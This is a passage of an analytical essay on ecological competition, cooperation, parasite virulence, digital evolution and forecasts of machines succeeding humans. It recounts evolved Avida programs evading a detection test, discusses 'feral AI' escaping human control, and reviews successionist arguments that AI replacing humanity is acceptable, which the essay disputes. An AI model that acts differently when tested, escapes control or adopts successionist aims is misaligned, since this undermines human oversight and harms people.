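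- *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the carrying capacities, the numbers each species would reach alone.
- *α* is the cost of one member of species 2 to species 1, counted in members of species 1, and *β* is the cost of one member of species 1 to species 2.

If *α* is 0, species 2 has no effect on species 1. If *α* is 1, an extra member of species 2 slows species 1's growth as much as an extra member of species 1 would. In one of Gause's experiments with two yeasts, *α* was about 3.15, mainly because the second yeast made over twice as much alcohol for its volume, and alcohol stops both from growing.

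The following figures are purely illustrative. Species 1 has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and species 2 has one of 800, while *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6. The numbers stop changing when both brackets equal zero:

*N*₁ + 0.5*N*₂ = 1,000

*N*₂ + 0.6*N*₁ = 800

Solving these gives *N*₁ = (1,000 − 400) / 0.7, or about 857, and *N*₂ = (800 − 600) / 0.7, or about 286. Both species survive, but in smaller numbers than each would reach alone. In the next table, only the capacity of species 2 changes.

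| Capacity of species 2 | Final number of species 1 | Final number of species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 800 | 857 | 286 |
| 1,500 | 357 | 1,286 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

To find the turning points, suppose species 2 has filled the space and a few members of species 1 arrive. They can multiply only if *K*₁ is greater than *αK*₂, which here requires species 2 to have a capacity below 2,000. Above that, species 1 dies out, even though its members are as healthy and fertile as before. Likewise, species 2 can establish itself only if *K*₂ is greater than *βK*₁, which is 600. The species coexist if both conditions hold. If neither holds, whichever species has a large enough head start keeps the other out.

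The table assumes that *α* stays at 0.5 however large species 2 becomes. But a rival's growth is dangerous only to the extent that the rival keeps using the same supplies. If species 2 grew because it had found a food that species 1 never eats, each of its members would probably harm species 1 less. If species 2 had a capacity of 2,500 and *α* were 0.1, species 1 would settle at about 798 instead of dying out.

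### Gause's experiments

Gause tested the equations by growing *P. caudatum* with a smaller relative, *P. aurelia*. Each day he gave them a fixed ration of fresh bacteria and removed a tenth of the population to count it. On the smaller of his two rations, *P. aurelia* alone grew to a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* alone to 64. Together they were using the whole ration by the fifth day, when there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. After that, *P. aurelia* kept increasing and displaced *P. caudatum* until none was left.

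The daily removals decided this result. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster, at a rate of 1.12 a day against 0.79, so it replaced more than its share of the individuals removed each time. The growth rates *b*₁ and *b*₂ do not appear in the conditions for coexistence above, but they matter when something keeps killing members of both species. Food consumption alone does not explain the result. For its volume, *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as *P. aurelia*, so Gause set *α* at 1.64 and *β* at 0.61. With those figures, both species stop growing when the food runs out, whatever the mixture, and neither would disappear.

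Which species won also depended on the conditions, so neither was fitter in all of them. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster once he left out a bacterium whose waste had been harming it, while *P. aurelia* still tolerated waste better. Either could win, depending on whether food or waste mattered more. In the first days of the mixed cultures, *P. caudatum* grew better beside its rival than alone.

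Gause's *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936) describes a different pair that coexisted in the same tube. *P. aurelia* ate mainly bacteria floating near the top, and *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast that had settled at the bottom. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but each had the advantage in its own layer. When the proportions of the two species shifted, competition restored them, within limits. Macmillan's textbook account, *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*, gives the same result for *P. bursaria* and *P. caudatum*, so *P. caudatum* could live indefinitely beside *P. bursaria* even though it died out beside *P. aurelia*.

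### How far competitive exclusion reaches

Competitive exclusion is the elimination of one species by another that depends on the same limiting resource. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin summarized the principle in 1960 as "complete competitors cannot coexist". Lobry illustrates it with two microbes in a chemostat, a vessel through which a nutrient solution flows at a steady rate. To survive, a microbe must grow as fast as the flow washes it away. In his example, at a flow of 0.5, one microbe can survive at a nutrient concentration of only 0.2. The other grows at a rate of 0.33 at that concentration, so it washes out. At a flow of 0.9, the second microbe excludes the first.

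The ecologist David Tilman turned this into a general rule. When several species depend on a single limiting resource, the one that can survive at the lowest level of it drives out the rest. But according to *Metabolic ecology of microbiomes*, microbes can coexist when each runs short of a different essential nutrient, provided the supply of each nutrient is large enough.

The principle has held up less well in the field. Lobry quotes the ecologist P. J. den Boer, who concluded in 1986 that closely related species share habitats more often than chance would predict, and who proposed a "coexistence principle" instead. Defenders can always reply that the species must differ in some way nobody has yet measured. This may be true, but it makes the principle hard to refute and of little use for prediction.

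Many ecologists now use a framework that Peter Chesson set out in 2000, often called modern coexistence theory. It separates how much species differ in what limits them (niche difference) from how much they differ in competitive ability. Ecologists often call differences in competitive ability "fitness differences", but as *Species coexistence in a changing world* explains, they do not mean fitness in the evolutionary sense. In the equations above, the overlap between the niches is

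*ρ* = √(*αβ*)

and the competitive advantage of species 1 is

*A* = (*K*₁/*K*₂) × √(*β*/*α*)

The species coexist if *A* lies between *ρ* and 1/*ρ*. In the example, *ρ* is about 0.55 and *A* is 1.37, which is within the required range of 0.55 to 1.83. If the capacity of species 2 rises to 2,000, *A* falls to 0.55 and species 1 dies out. A far weaker competitor survives if the niches overlap very little, but if they overlap completely, *ρ* is 1 and the slightest advantage is enough for one species to exclude the other.

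Critics point out that the two quantities are not independent, since a change in *α* alters both *ρ* and *A* in the formulas. The framework is still useful for thinking about newcomers. According to *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, theory predicts that an invader with an unusual niche will establish itself more easily but do less harm to the residents, while a stronger competitor will establish itself more easily and do more harm. These differences can also change as species evolve. *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* describes a yeast and a bacterium that evolved in the laboratory. Differences in competitive ability explained about 48 per cent of the variation in how strongly pairs of strains coexisted, and niche differences about 9 per cent. The study covers only one pair of species, but it suggests that coexistence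 can break down when one species' competitive ability improves faster than the other's.

### When the equations would apply to people and machines

The competition equations treat *α* and *β* as constants and leave out trade, law, foresight and changes in behaviour. Trade can turn a rival's presence into a gain, which would make *α* negative. A law can reserve land or water for the weaker side, and people who see their share shrinking can respond while they are still numerous. But a rival may have foresight too, and the equations also leave out war, theft and fraud, so adding the missing factors would not always make the outcome more peaceful.

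Falling birth rates show that a shortage of resources does not currently limit most human populations, so human numbers fit even the single-species equation badly.

Competitive exclusion carries over to humans and machines only if both need the same limiting resource, one whose shortage holds down their numbers. People and steam engines both use oxygen, but neither runs short of it. AI systems need chips and electricity, and their data centres take up land and often use water for cooling. People also need electricity, land and water. If machines took so much of any of these that people could not grow enough food or heat their homes, *α* would be well above zero and the illustrative table would be a fair warning. If supply grew as fast as the machines' demand, *α* would be close to zero and even a vast number of machines would not exclude people in this way. Exclusion does not require hostility,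 since *P. aurelia* displaced *P. caudatum* without attacking it.

### Why helping evolves

Gause named mutual help as another way for a mixture of species to become stable. Darwin's difficulty over the man who dies for his comrades applies to any help that costs the helper offspring. In 1964 the English biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a condition under which such help spreads:

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Giving up one offspring so that a full sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, because half of three is more than one, but doing the same for a first cousin does not.

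The rule follows from the selection term of the Price equation. Let *x* be 1 for an individual that helps and 0 for one that does not, and let *y* be the same for its partner. An individual's fitness is some baseline, minus *Cx* for the help it gives, plus *By* for the help it receives. The covariance of fitness with helping is then *B* Cov(*x*, *y*) − *C* Var(*x*), where Var(*x*) is the variance of *x*. This is positive when *rB* > *C*, where relatedness, *r*, is Cov(*x*, *y*)/Var(*x*). Relatedness in this sense measures how much more often helpers have helpers as partners than non-helpers do. Common descent is the usual cause of this difference, so the rule explains sterile worker ants but not the help that bees give to clover.

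Unrelated animals can benefit from helping each other if they are likely to meet again. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed this in 1971, and in 1981 Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod analysed a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b* from each act of help, and the chance of another meeting is always *w*. Two reciprocators each gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) on average. A cheat who meets a reciprocator gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Reciprocating therefore does better if *w* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the receiver gains three times what the giver loses, the chance of meeting again must be above one in three. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for hungry companions, who often return the favour. Reciprocity fails when partners cannot recognise each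 other, rarely meet, or differ so much in power that one has nothing to lose if the other stops helping.

Animals and plants can also leave or penalise a bad partner. On coral reefs, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat parasites off larger fish but prefer the mucus on their skin. A larger fish that loses mucus may swim off to another cleaner, which limits the cheating. Soybean plants house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. When Toby Kiers and colleagues prevented some of the bacteria from doing this, in an experiment published in 2003, the plants cut the oxygen supply to them, and those bacteria left fewer than half as many offspring. A plant can limit cheating in this way without understanding the exchange.

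A mutualism, a relation between two species in which both gain reproductively, can determine the outcome of competition. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* describes an experiment in which two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* competed for the same sugar. When the researchers supplied plenty of amino acids, the faster-growing strain drove out the slower one. When both strains had to get their amino acids from a third bacterium, they coexisted, because their dependence on it slowed their growth.

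Mutualisms break down when one side can get the benefit with less effort elsewhere. After 22 years of nitrogen fertiliser on experimental plots in Michigan, clover's root bacteria had evolved to help their hosts less. Plants need the bacteria less when the soil is rich in nitrogen, so selection for good bacterial partners weakens. Butler's machines would similarly need humans less once they could reproduce by themselves. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that kinship, reciprocity and the other routes to cooperation would fail between AIs and humans.

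### Whether parasites spare their hosts

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has brought parasites into the dispute over AI. According to one rule, parasites evolve to be gentle, because a parasite that kills its host destroys its own habitat. The usual evidence for this is the myxoma virus. It causes a harmless skin tumour in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but a lethal disease in European rabbits. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control its wild European rabbits, and the original strain killed about 99.8 per cent of those it infected. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly milder strains became dominant within two years, though they still killed 90 to 99 per cent.

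Mosquitoes carry the virus from one rabbit's skin to another's, so a rabbit that lives longer passes on more virus. But *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* adds that rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains, and so moderately severe ones spread best. This is an example of the trade-off theory of virulence, which Roy Anderson and Robert May developed around 1980. In a simple version, the number of new infections that one infected animal causes among susceptible animals is

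*R*₀ = *T* / (*u* + *v* + *g*)

where *T* is the number of animals it infects per day and *u*, *v* and *g* are the daily rates of death from other causes, death from the infection, and recovery. If *T* stayed the same for every strain, a lower *v* would always produce more infections, and the comforting rule would be right. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often both spreads faster and does more damage.

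Suppose that *u* and *g* add up to 0.05. A severe strain with *T* at 0.5 and *v* at 0.20 causes 2 new infections, and a harmless one with *T* at 0.1 and *v* at 0 also causes 2. An intermediate strain, with *T* at 0.4 and *v* at 0.05, causes 4. Selection favours the intermediate strain, which still kills about half its hosts if *u* is negligible.

The later history of myxoma fits this theory better than the comforting rule. Australian rabbits evolved resistance, and *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* suggests that this resistance probably selected for more virulent viruses. When researchers infected laboratory rabbits, which lacked this resistance, with Australian strains from the 1990s, the rabbits' immune systems collapsed. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that some of these strains killed faster than the virus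 of 1950. Wild rabbits survived as a species partly because they breed several times a year and so could evolve quickly too.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* can kill its hosts by infecting the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which upsets their balance of salts and water and can stop the heart. In a 2019 global assessment, Ben Scheele and colleagues blamed it for declines in 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct. Only 12 per cent of the declining species showed signs of recovery. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* puts the number of described amphibian species at more than 8,400, so the fungus may have eliminated about 1 per cent of them. Max Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that the data did not establish which species the fungus had affected, or how many. The losses are better documented in some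 places, such as the Caribbean island of Dominica, where a large frog called the mountain chicken lost over 85 per cent of its population in less than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

The fungus does not always cause such collapses. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infection in amphibians predates first known epizootic in Costa Rica* notes that the fungus appears to persist alongside its hosts in South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, and that some lineages are less virulent than others. But selection does little to make it less deadly to any particular species. Researchers have found it in 1,375 amphibian species, some of which tolerate the infection. Traders have carried it around the world, particularly with the North American bullfrog, which people farm for food. When a rare frog dies out, the fungus loses only a small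 share of its hosts. The kind of dependence Butler counted on therefore protects a particular host only while nothing else can replace it.

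## 1988 to 2003: programs that evolve, and forecasts that machines will succeed us

Butler had to argue by analogy, because no machine of his time could copy itself. By 1990 researchers could test parts of his argument directly, using short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Around the same time, a few scientists forecast that machines would take over from humans, and the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect.

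### Tierra

Programmers had used evolution to solve problems since the 1960s, but they decided what counted as success and their software did the copying. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that copied themselves, so that nobody would have to define fitness for them. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, the simulated computer he built, which had a simple language of 32 instructions.

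He started it with one program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor. The ancestor finds markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of free memory that long. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. The copy starts running as a separate program, and the ancestor begins another copy.

The programs compete for memory and processor time. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions, and a routine called the slicer gives each program short turns on the processor. A program takes a little over 800 steps to copy itself. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs and their unfinished offspring fill four-fifths of the memory, and a second routine, the reaper, begins deleting programs. It deletes the oldest first, but programs that make errors move up the queue. Tierra also flips a random bit every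 10,000 steps and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. The programs vary, inherit their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies, as Lewontin's conditions require. The selection was blind because Ray did not choose which programs to copy.

Parasites usually appeared within a few million steps. In one case, a flipped bit in instruction 42 turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that had no copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not write in each other's memory, so they could use the copying routine of a full-length neighbour. Each parasite had only 45 instructions to copy, so parasites spread faster than their hosts where Ray's settings favoured small programs. When hosts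 became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. Ray calls the parasite a "superior competitor", although it cannot survive without its host.

Some programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions then evolved that could get round it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the parasite's processor ended up holding the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on it made copies of the hyper-parasite. This wiped out the parasites and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside others of their kind then took over. Cheats of 27 instructions later invaded by sitting between two cooperating programs and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

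Parasites could also help competing hosts coexist. Ray put host programs of 20 different lengths together with mutation switched off, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the trial with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 kinds of host remained after 35 million steps.

Ray's rules made these strategies possible, though nobody designed them. He allowed programs to run each other's code and set how much processor time each got for its length. When he favoured long programs, they grew in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Two populations died out after their programs grew about tenfold, probably because longer programs pick up more copying errors, which left too few working offspring. Selection favoured longer programs at each step, regardless of whether the population would survive.

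### Avida

Tierra's programs evolved new ways to reproduce but performed no other tasks. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether programs could also evolve a complex skill by small steps. They used Avida, a similar system in which a program gets extra processor time for performing logical operations on 32-bit strings.

Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program and the other 35 did nothing. Each copy carried an average of 0.225 mutations, and each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The researchers rewarded programs for performing any of nine functions, multiplying a program's processor time by 2 for the easiest and by 32 for the hardest, called EQU. EQU compares two strings and outputs a one wherever they match. The shortest program for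 EQU that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions. They ran each population for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of the original program.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more variants than the others, about 21 million each compared with 12 million, but none evolved it. EQU evolved only in populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions, though no particular simpler function was essential.

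Programs rarely evolved EQU by a direct route. In the population that the researchers traced most closely, EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, 18 of them harmful. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation, EQU disappeared.

Avida lies between breeding and blind selection, because the programs copied themselves but people chose which skills to reward. The experiment shows that selection can assemble a working mechanism that nobody wrote. It also shows that this can be slow, since more than half the populations failed to evolve something a programmer can write in 19 instructions. Selection has difficulty producing an ability that is useful only once it is complete. AI developers can train such an ability directly, so they do not face this limit.

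### Evading a test, and starting from random code

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects dozens of researchers' anecdotes. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he used in the test. He then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Programs evolved that randomly varied whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. None of these programs could understand that Ofria was testing it; the fast copiers that remained were those his test had failed to detect.

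Ray recalls that Steen Rasmussen, a researcher at Los Alamos, wanted self-copying programs to arise on their own rather than descend from a working ancestor. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google reported that this can happen. They started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each, then repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as one program and separated them. In about 40 per cent of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds.

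Natural selection can therefore occur without biology and without a designer who writes the first self-copying program. These experiments did not show that it produces great ability, however. Ray hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main groups of animals appeared, but conceded that his first results fell far short. None of these programs evolved the ability to do anything useful outside its simulation. They also could not have left it, because the real computer handled them only as data, like the text of a letter.

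### Viruses and worms outside the laboratory

Computer viruses and worms, which copy themselves from one machine to another, have spread outside closed environments since the 1980s. In November 1988 a worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, disrupted thousands of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Selection acts on such programs because security software deletes the ones it recognises and the others keep spreading.

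But people supply most of the variation in computer viruses. In *Artificial Life* (1990), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin compared viruses with a list of the properties of living things and found that they had nearly all of them. The main exception was that viruses evolved mostly through human programmers. Ray explains that almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, which is why he designed Tierra's language to tolerate mutation. Some viruses do alter their own code, but only because programmers wrote that ability into them. In 2016 the creator of Mirai, a program that took over home cameras and routers, published its source code, and other criminals soon released dozens of versions, nearly all of them modified by programmers.

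Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls computer viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, meaning AI that has escaped human control and reproduces by itself. Attackers and defenders have competed for decades without a true catastrophe, and he expects the same with feral AI. The record is less reassuring than he suggests. People did most of the adapting on both sides, so we can't infer from it how defenders would fare against programs that could improve themselves without breaking, and AI agents that rewrite their own code already exist. Hardware requirements do support Boudry's view, because a virus once fitted on a floppy disk, whereas the most capable AI models need expensive chips and so could run undetected in fewer places.

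### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Farmer and Belin expected living, evolving artificial organisms to emerge fully by about 2050. They thought these organisms would evolve as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had wrongly supposed animals do, by passing on what they acquire during life. Their example is a giraffe that engineers its young to have longer necks because it thinks they would benefit. Cars already change in a similar way when engineers revise the blueprints. Farmer and Belin predicted that machines would eventually control their own blueprints. Change would then be much faster than in biology, because design would replace random variation and each generation would inherit the improvements directly.

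This part of the forecast has held up well, but it is less Darwinian than it looks. When a machine redesigns its successor, the change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and its direction depends on the machine's goals. Selection still acts between lineages, favouring those whose redesigns happen to leave more copies. Faster change is also not necessarily an improvement. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If the agents judge the variants by a mistaken standard, searching more widely leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

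Farmer and Belin also expected economic and political pressure to produce machines at least as intelligent as people, which might then compete with them. They saw no reason to think humans could not be replaced, since no species has lasted forever. That is true, but we cannot infer from it what will replace humans, or whether it will happen in a century or a million years. Farmer and Belin thought the outcome was open. They warned particularly against military uses and wanted people to shape the first artificial organisms while that was still possible.

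### Moravec and the American mammals

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, was more certain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that human culture still depends on human bodies but stores more and more of its information in machines. In his view, once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can continue without people, and human DNA will have lost "the evolutionary race". This is Butler's condition again, that machines need humans only until they can reproduce alone. Humans would then be unnecessary, but it doesn't follow from this alone that anything would remove them.

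In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His evidence came from South America, which was once an island continent populated by marsupials. He wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated nearly all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the book with alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

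Palaeontologists now describe the exchange differently. Many of the southern mammals were placentals too, including ground sloths, armadillos, monkeys and the native hoofed animals that Moravec apparently mistook for marsupial deer. The exchange also took millions of years, not thousands. A few species began crossing in both directions about nine million years ago, before the land bridge was complete, and most of the crossings happened in the last three million years.

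Francisco Prevosti and colleagues concluded in 2013 that South America's large pouched predators, which ought to be Moravec's best case, were already in decline before comparable northern carnivores arrived. *Thylacosmilus*, a pouched predator with sabre teeth, disappeared about three million years ago, and the earliest known South American fossils of true sabre-toothed cats are younger than that.

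The exchange was still lopsided, and about half of South America's mammal genera today descend from northern immigrants. Juan Carrillo and colleagues analysed some 20,000 fossil finds in 2020 to learn why. They found that native South American mammals died out more often. Northern mammals did not migrate at a higher rate than southern ones, and the immigrants did not form new species faster. Competition may have contributed to the extinctions, but so may new predators and a cooler, drier climate, and these causes are hard to separate using the fossils. Giant ground sloths lived beside the northern immigrants until roughly 12,000 years ago. They died out after humans arrived, at about the same time as South America's horses and sabre-toothed cats, which had come from the north. Opossums, which are marsupials, spread north and now live as far as Canada.

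Moravec's general rule also fails. New Zealand has acquired about 2,000 wild plant species from abroad, roughly doubling its flora, and had lost only three native ones according to a count published in 2002. More may disappear later, since plants can decline for centuries, but "almost never survive" is plainly wrong. Defining "superior competitor" as whichever species wins would make the rule true but useless for prediction. Ray's parasite could multiply faster than the ancestor, yet the two coexisted indefinitely when he grew them together.

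Humans, whom Moravec mentions only in passing, would have been a better example for him. People probably helped to exterminate many of the large animals of the Americas and Australia, mainly by hunting them. Boudry accepts humans as an exception to his view that predators rarely wipe out their prey, but he replies that feral AIs would have to compete with tame ones as well as with people. That competition would help people only if the tame AIs were about as capable as the feral ones and stayed on the human side.

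Moravec also makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on the mammal example. He argues that robot firms would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and push prices beyond what people could pay. In the competition equations, the firms' demand would raise *α*, the harm that each machine does to humans. But whether people went hungry would also depend on their incomes, and many people own land and shares or can vote themselves a pension.

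In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) proposed that voters protect themselves by taxing robot firms and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth, so that everyone could live on the proceeds. Engineers would build obedience to the law into the firms' software, and law-abiding firms would suppress outlaws. Anyone who wanted to become a superintelligent machine would have to leave Earth. As in Huxley's garden, people would restrain competition within a boundary, in this case the whole planet. Moravec himself described a weakness in this plan. He expected robot firms to understand their customers so well that they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers", and those customers are also the voters who are supposed to control the firms.

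### Whether the successors would be better

Moravec called the machines humanity's children and a "worthy successor", and did not regard this future as a defeat. Others have held similar views since. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are descendants of humanity just as future space colonists would be, and that evolution gives people no general reason to favour one kind of descendant over another. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a gathering of people who think it wrong to hold AI back for humanity's sake, even if humans go extinct. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though they may not have agreed.

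The most eminent supporter is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says we should embrace it with courage and pride. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports four premises from a talk he gave in Shanghai: the world has no consensus on how to proceed, people will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass today's human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. He also hopes for decentralised cooperation between humans and AIs, and according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it is unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

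The premise about power is doubtful among people, where money, political office and armies count for at least as much as intelligence. Even if all four premises are true, they only predict who will hold power, not whether that would be good. Moore made a similar point when he argued that showing something is "more evolved" does not prove it is "better". Tierra illustrates the difference. Under one of Ray's settings, the programs that spread had lost the ability to copy themselves, and under another they grew to hundreds of times the ancestor's length. Both kinds were fitter than their rivals, and a rule about processor time determined which kind spread.

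Hanson's argument about descendants does not depend on fitness, so it needs a different answer. AIs do inherit a great deal from people, including most of what they learn from human writing. But parents who are proud of one child do not usually let it starve the others, and the people machines might displace include everyone's ordinary children. Someone could still argue that a world of machines would be better, but they would have to explain what the machines' lives would be like, starting with whether they felt anything, and why people could not keep living alongside them.

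*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests another reason for the idea's popularity. Thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and a belief that presents our replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain, so it spreads whether or not it is true. This account is plausible, but it does not show that the belief is false, since comforting beliefs are sometimes correct. Predictions of doom also spread for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

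## 2004 to 2019: whether machines that did not evolve would compete with us

Butler, Farmer and Belin, and Moravec all wrote about machines that evolve. After 2000, more writers began to ask what machines would do if they were designed by people rather than shaped by natural selection. Two leaders of this change, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, began with evolution.

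### Bostrom on where competition leads

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argued that although evolution led from microbes to people, it may not carry on to something better. He imagined a population of minds that run as software, including both AIs and "uploads" (detailed simulations of particular human brains). Software takes minutes to copy, so such a population could evolve far faster than a biological one.

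He described two ways this could go wrong. In one, the minds hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules that work better than their own faculties, until the economy is efficient but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, they stay conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom suggested that humour, art and play persisted among humans partly because they are hard to fake and so advertise health and intelligence, as a peacock's tail does. Minds that could prove their abilities with less effort would gain nothing by playing, and those that stopped would have more resources to copy themselves.

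Even a slight advantage would be enough for the minds that only work to become the majority. Suppose the population has a fixed size and these minds start as 1 per cent of it. If they leave 1 per cent more copies in each generation than the rest, they make up half the population after about 460 generations and 99 per cent after about 920. Reaching half would take more than 11,000 years at 25 years to a human generation, but about fifteen months at one generation a day.

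Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making authority, such as a democratic world government or a well-designed machine. It could tax or forbid whatever made the joyless minds spread. Like Huxley's gardener, it would have to keep working, and its rules would have to cover everyone, since a single exempt competitor could outgrow the others. Bostrom accepted that such an authority might be oppressive, and it would have no rival to correct it.

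Bostrom showed that things people value can disappear if those who have them leave fewer copies of themselves. He did not show that they do leave fewer, and friendship and play may well make people better at their work. The loss could also happen without any conflict between machines and humans. His scenarios are a reason to doubt that a fitter successor would be a better one.

### How much selection machines undergo

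Yudkowsky later became one of the best-known people to warn that AI could kill everyone, but he did not think machines would become that dangerous by evolving. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he replied to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger held that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky responded by asking how much selection pressure those conditions produce.

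A mutation that gives its bearer a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to a whole population. If it spreads, this takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000, by the standard approximation 2 ln(*N*)/*s*, where *N* is the population size and *s* the advantage. A complex organ needs many such mutations, each building on the last. DNA can support this because copying introduces about one error per hundred million letters in each generation.

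Firms compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new firms, but a spin-off inherits little of its parent's character, because much of that character comes from senior managers, who cannot be copied into the new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection cannot accumulate for more than about four generations. Yudkowsky also argued that selection supplies too little information. Eliminating half of a set of candidates supplies at most one bit, so a few rounds of bankruptcy supply only a few, while a complicated business plan may take hundreds or thousands of bits to specify, and people supply the rest by thinking. The American shops of the 1990s fit this account, since managers had designed the formats that the successful chains copied.

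His other case was nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves. These could copy themselves perfectly for thousands of generations. Perfect copies do not vary, so the covariance in the Price equation would be zero. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the devices' instructions so that a single wrong bit would scramble them all. An assembly fault might still pass from parent to offspring, but Yudkowsky expected its effect on reproduction to be tiny. In his example, a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a faulty one every 999.99999 seconds. The faulty line would need about 3,200 years to get one generation ahead of the normal one, and the devices would run out of material long before that.

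Yudkowsky ended by listing conditions under which selection is strong enough to build complex adaptations. AI models meet one of these conditions better than firms do because they can be copied exactly, but exact copying does not give them an advantage on every condition.

| Yudkowsky's condition | Firms | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Entities that replicate | Occasionally, through spin-offs and branches | Easily, since a model is a file |
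| Faithful inheritance over many generations | Poor | Exact for copies, partial for retrained successors |
| Substantial variation in traits | Large | None among exact copies, large between models |
| Substantial variation in reproduction | Large | Very large, since a few models get most of the use |
| A lasting link between traits and reproduction | Weak | Depends on what developers and users go on preferring |
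| Frequent births, through many repetitions | Few generations so far | Perhaps ten to twenty major versions in the longest lines |

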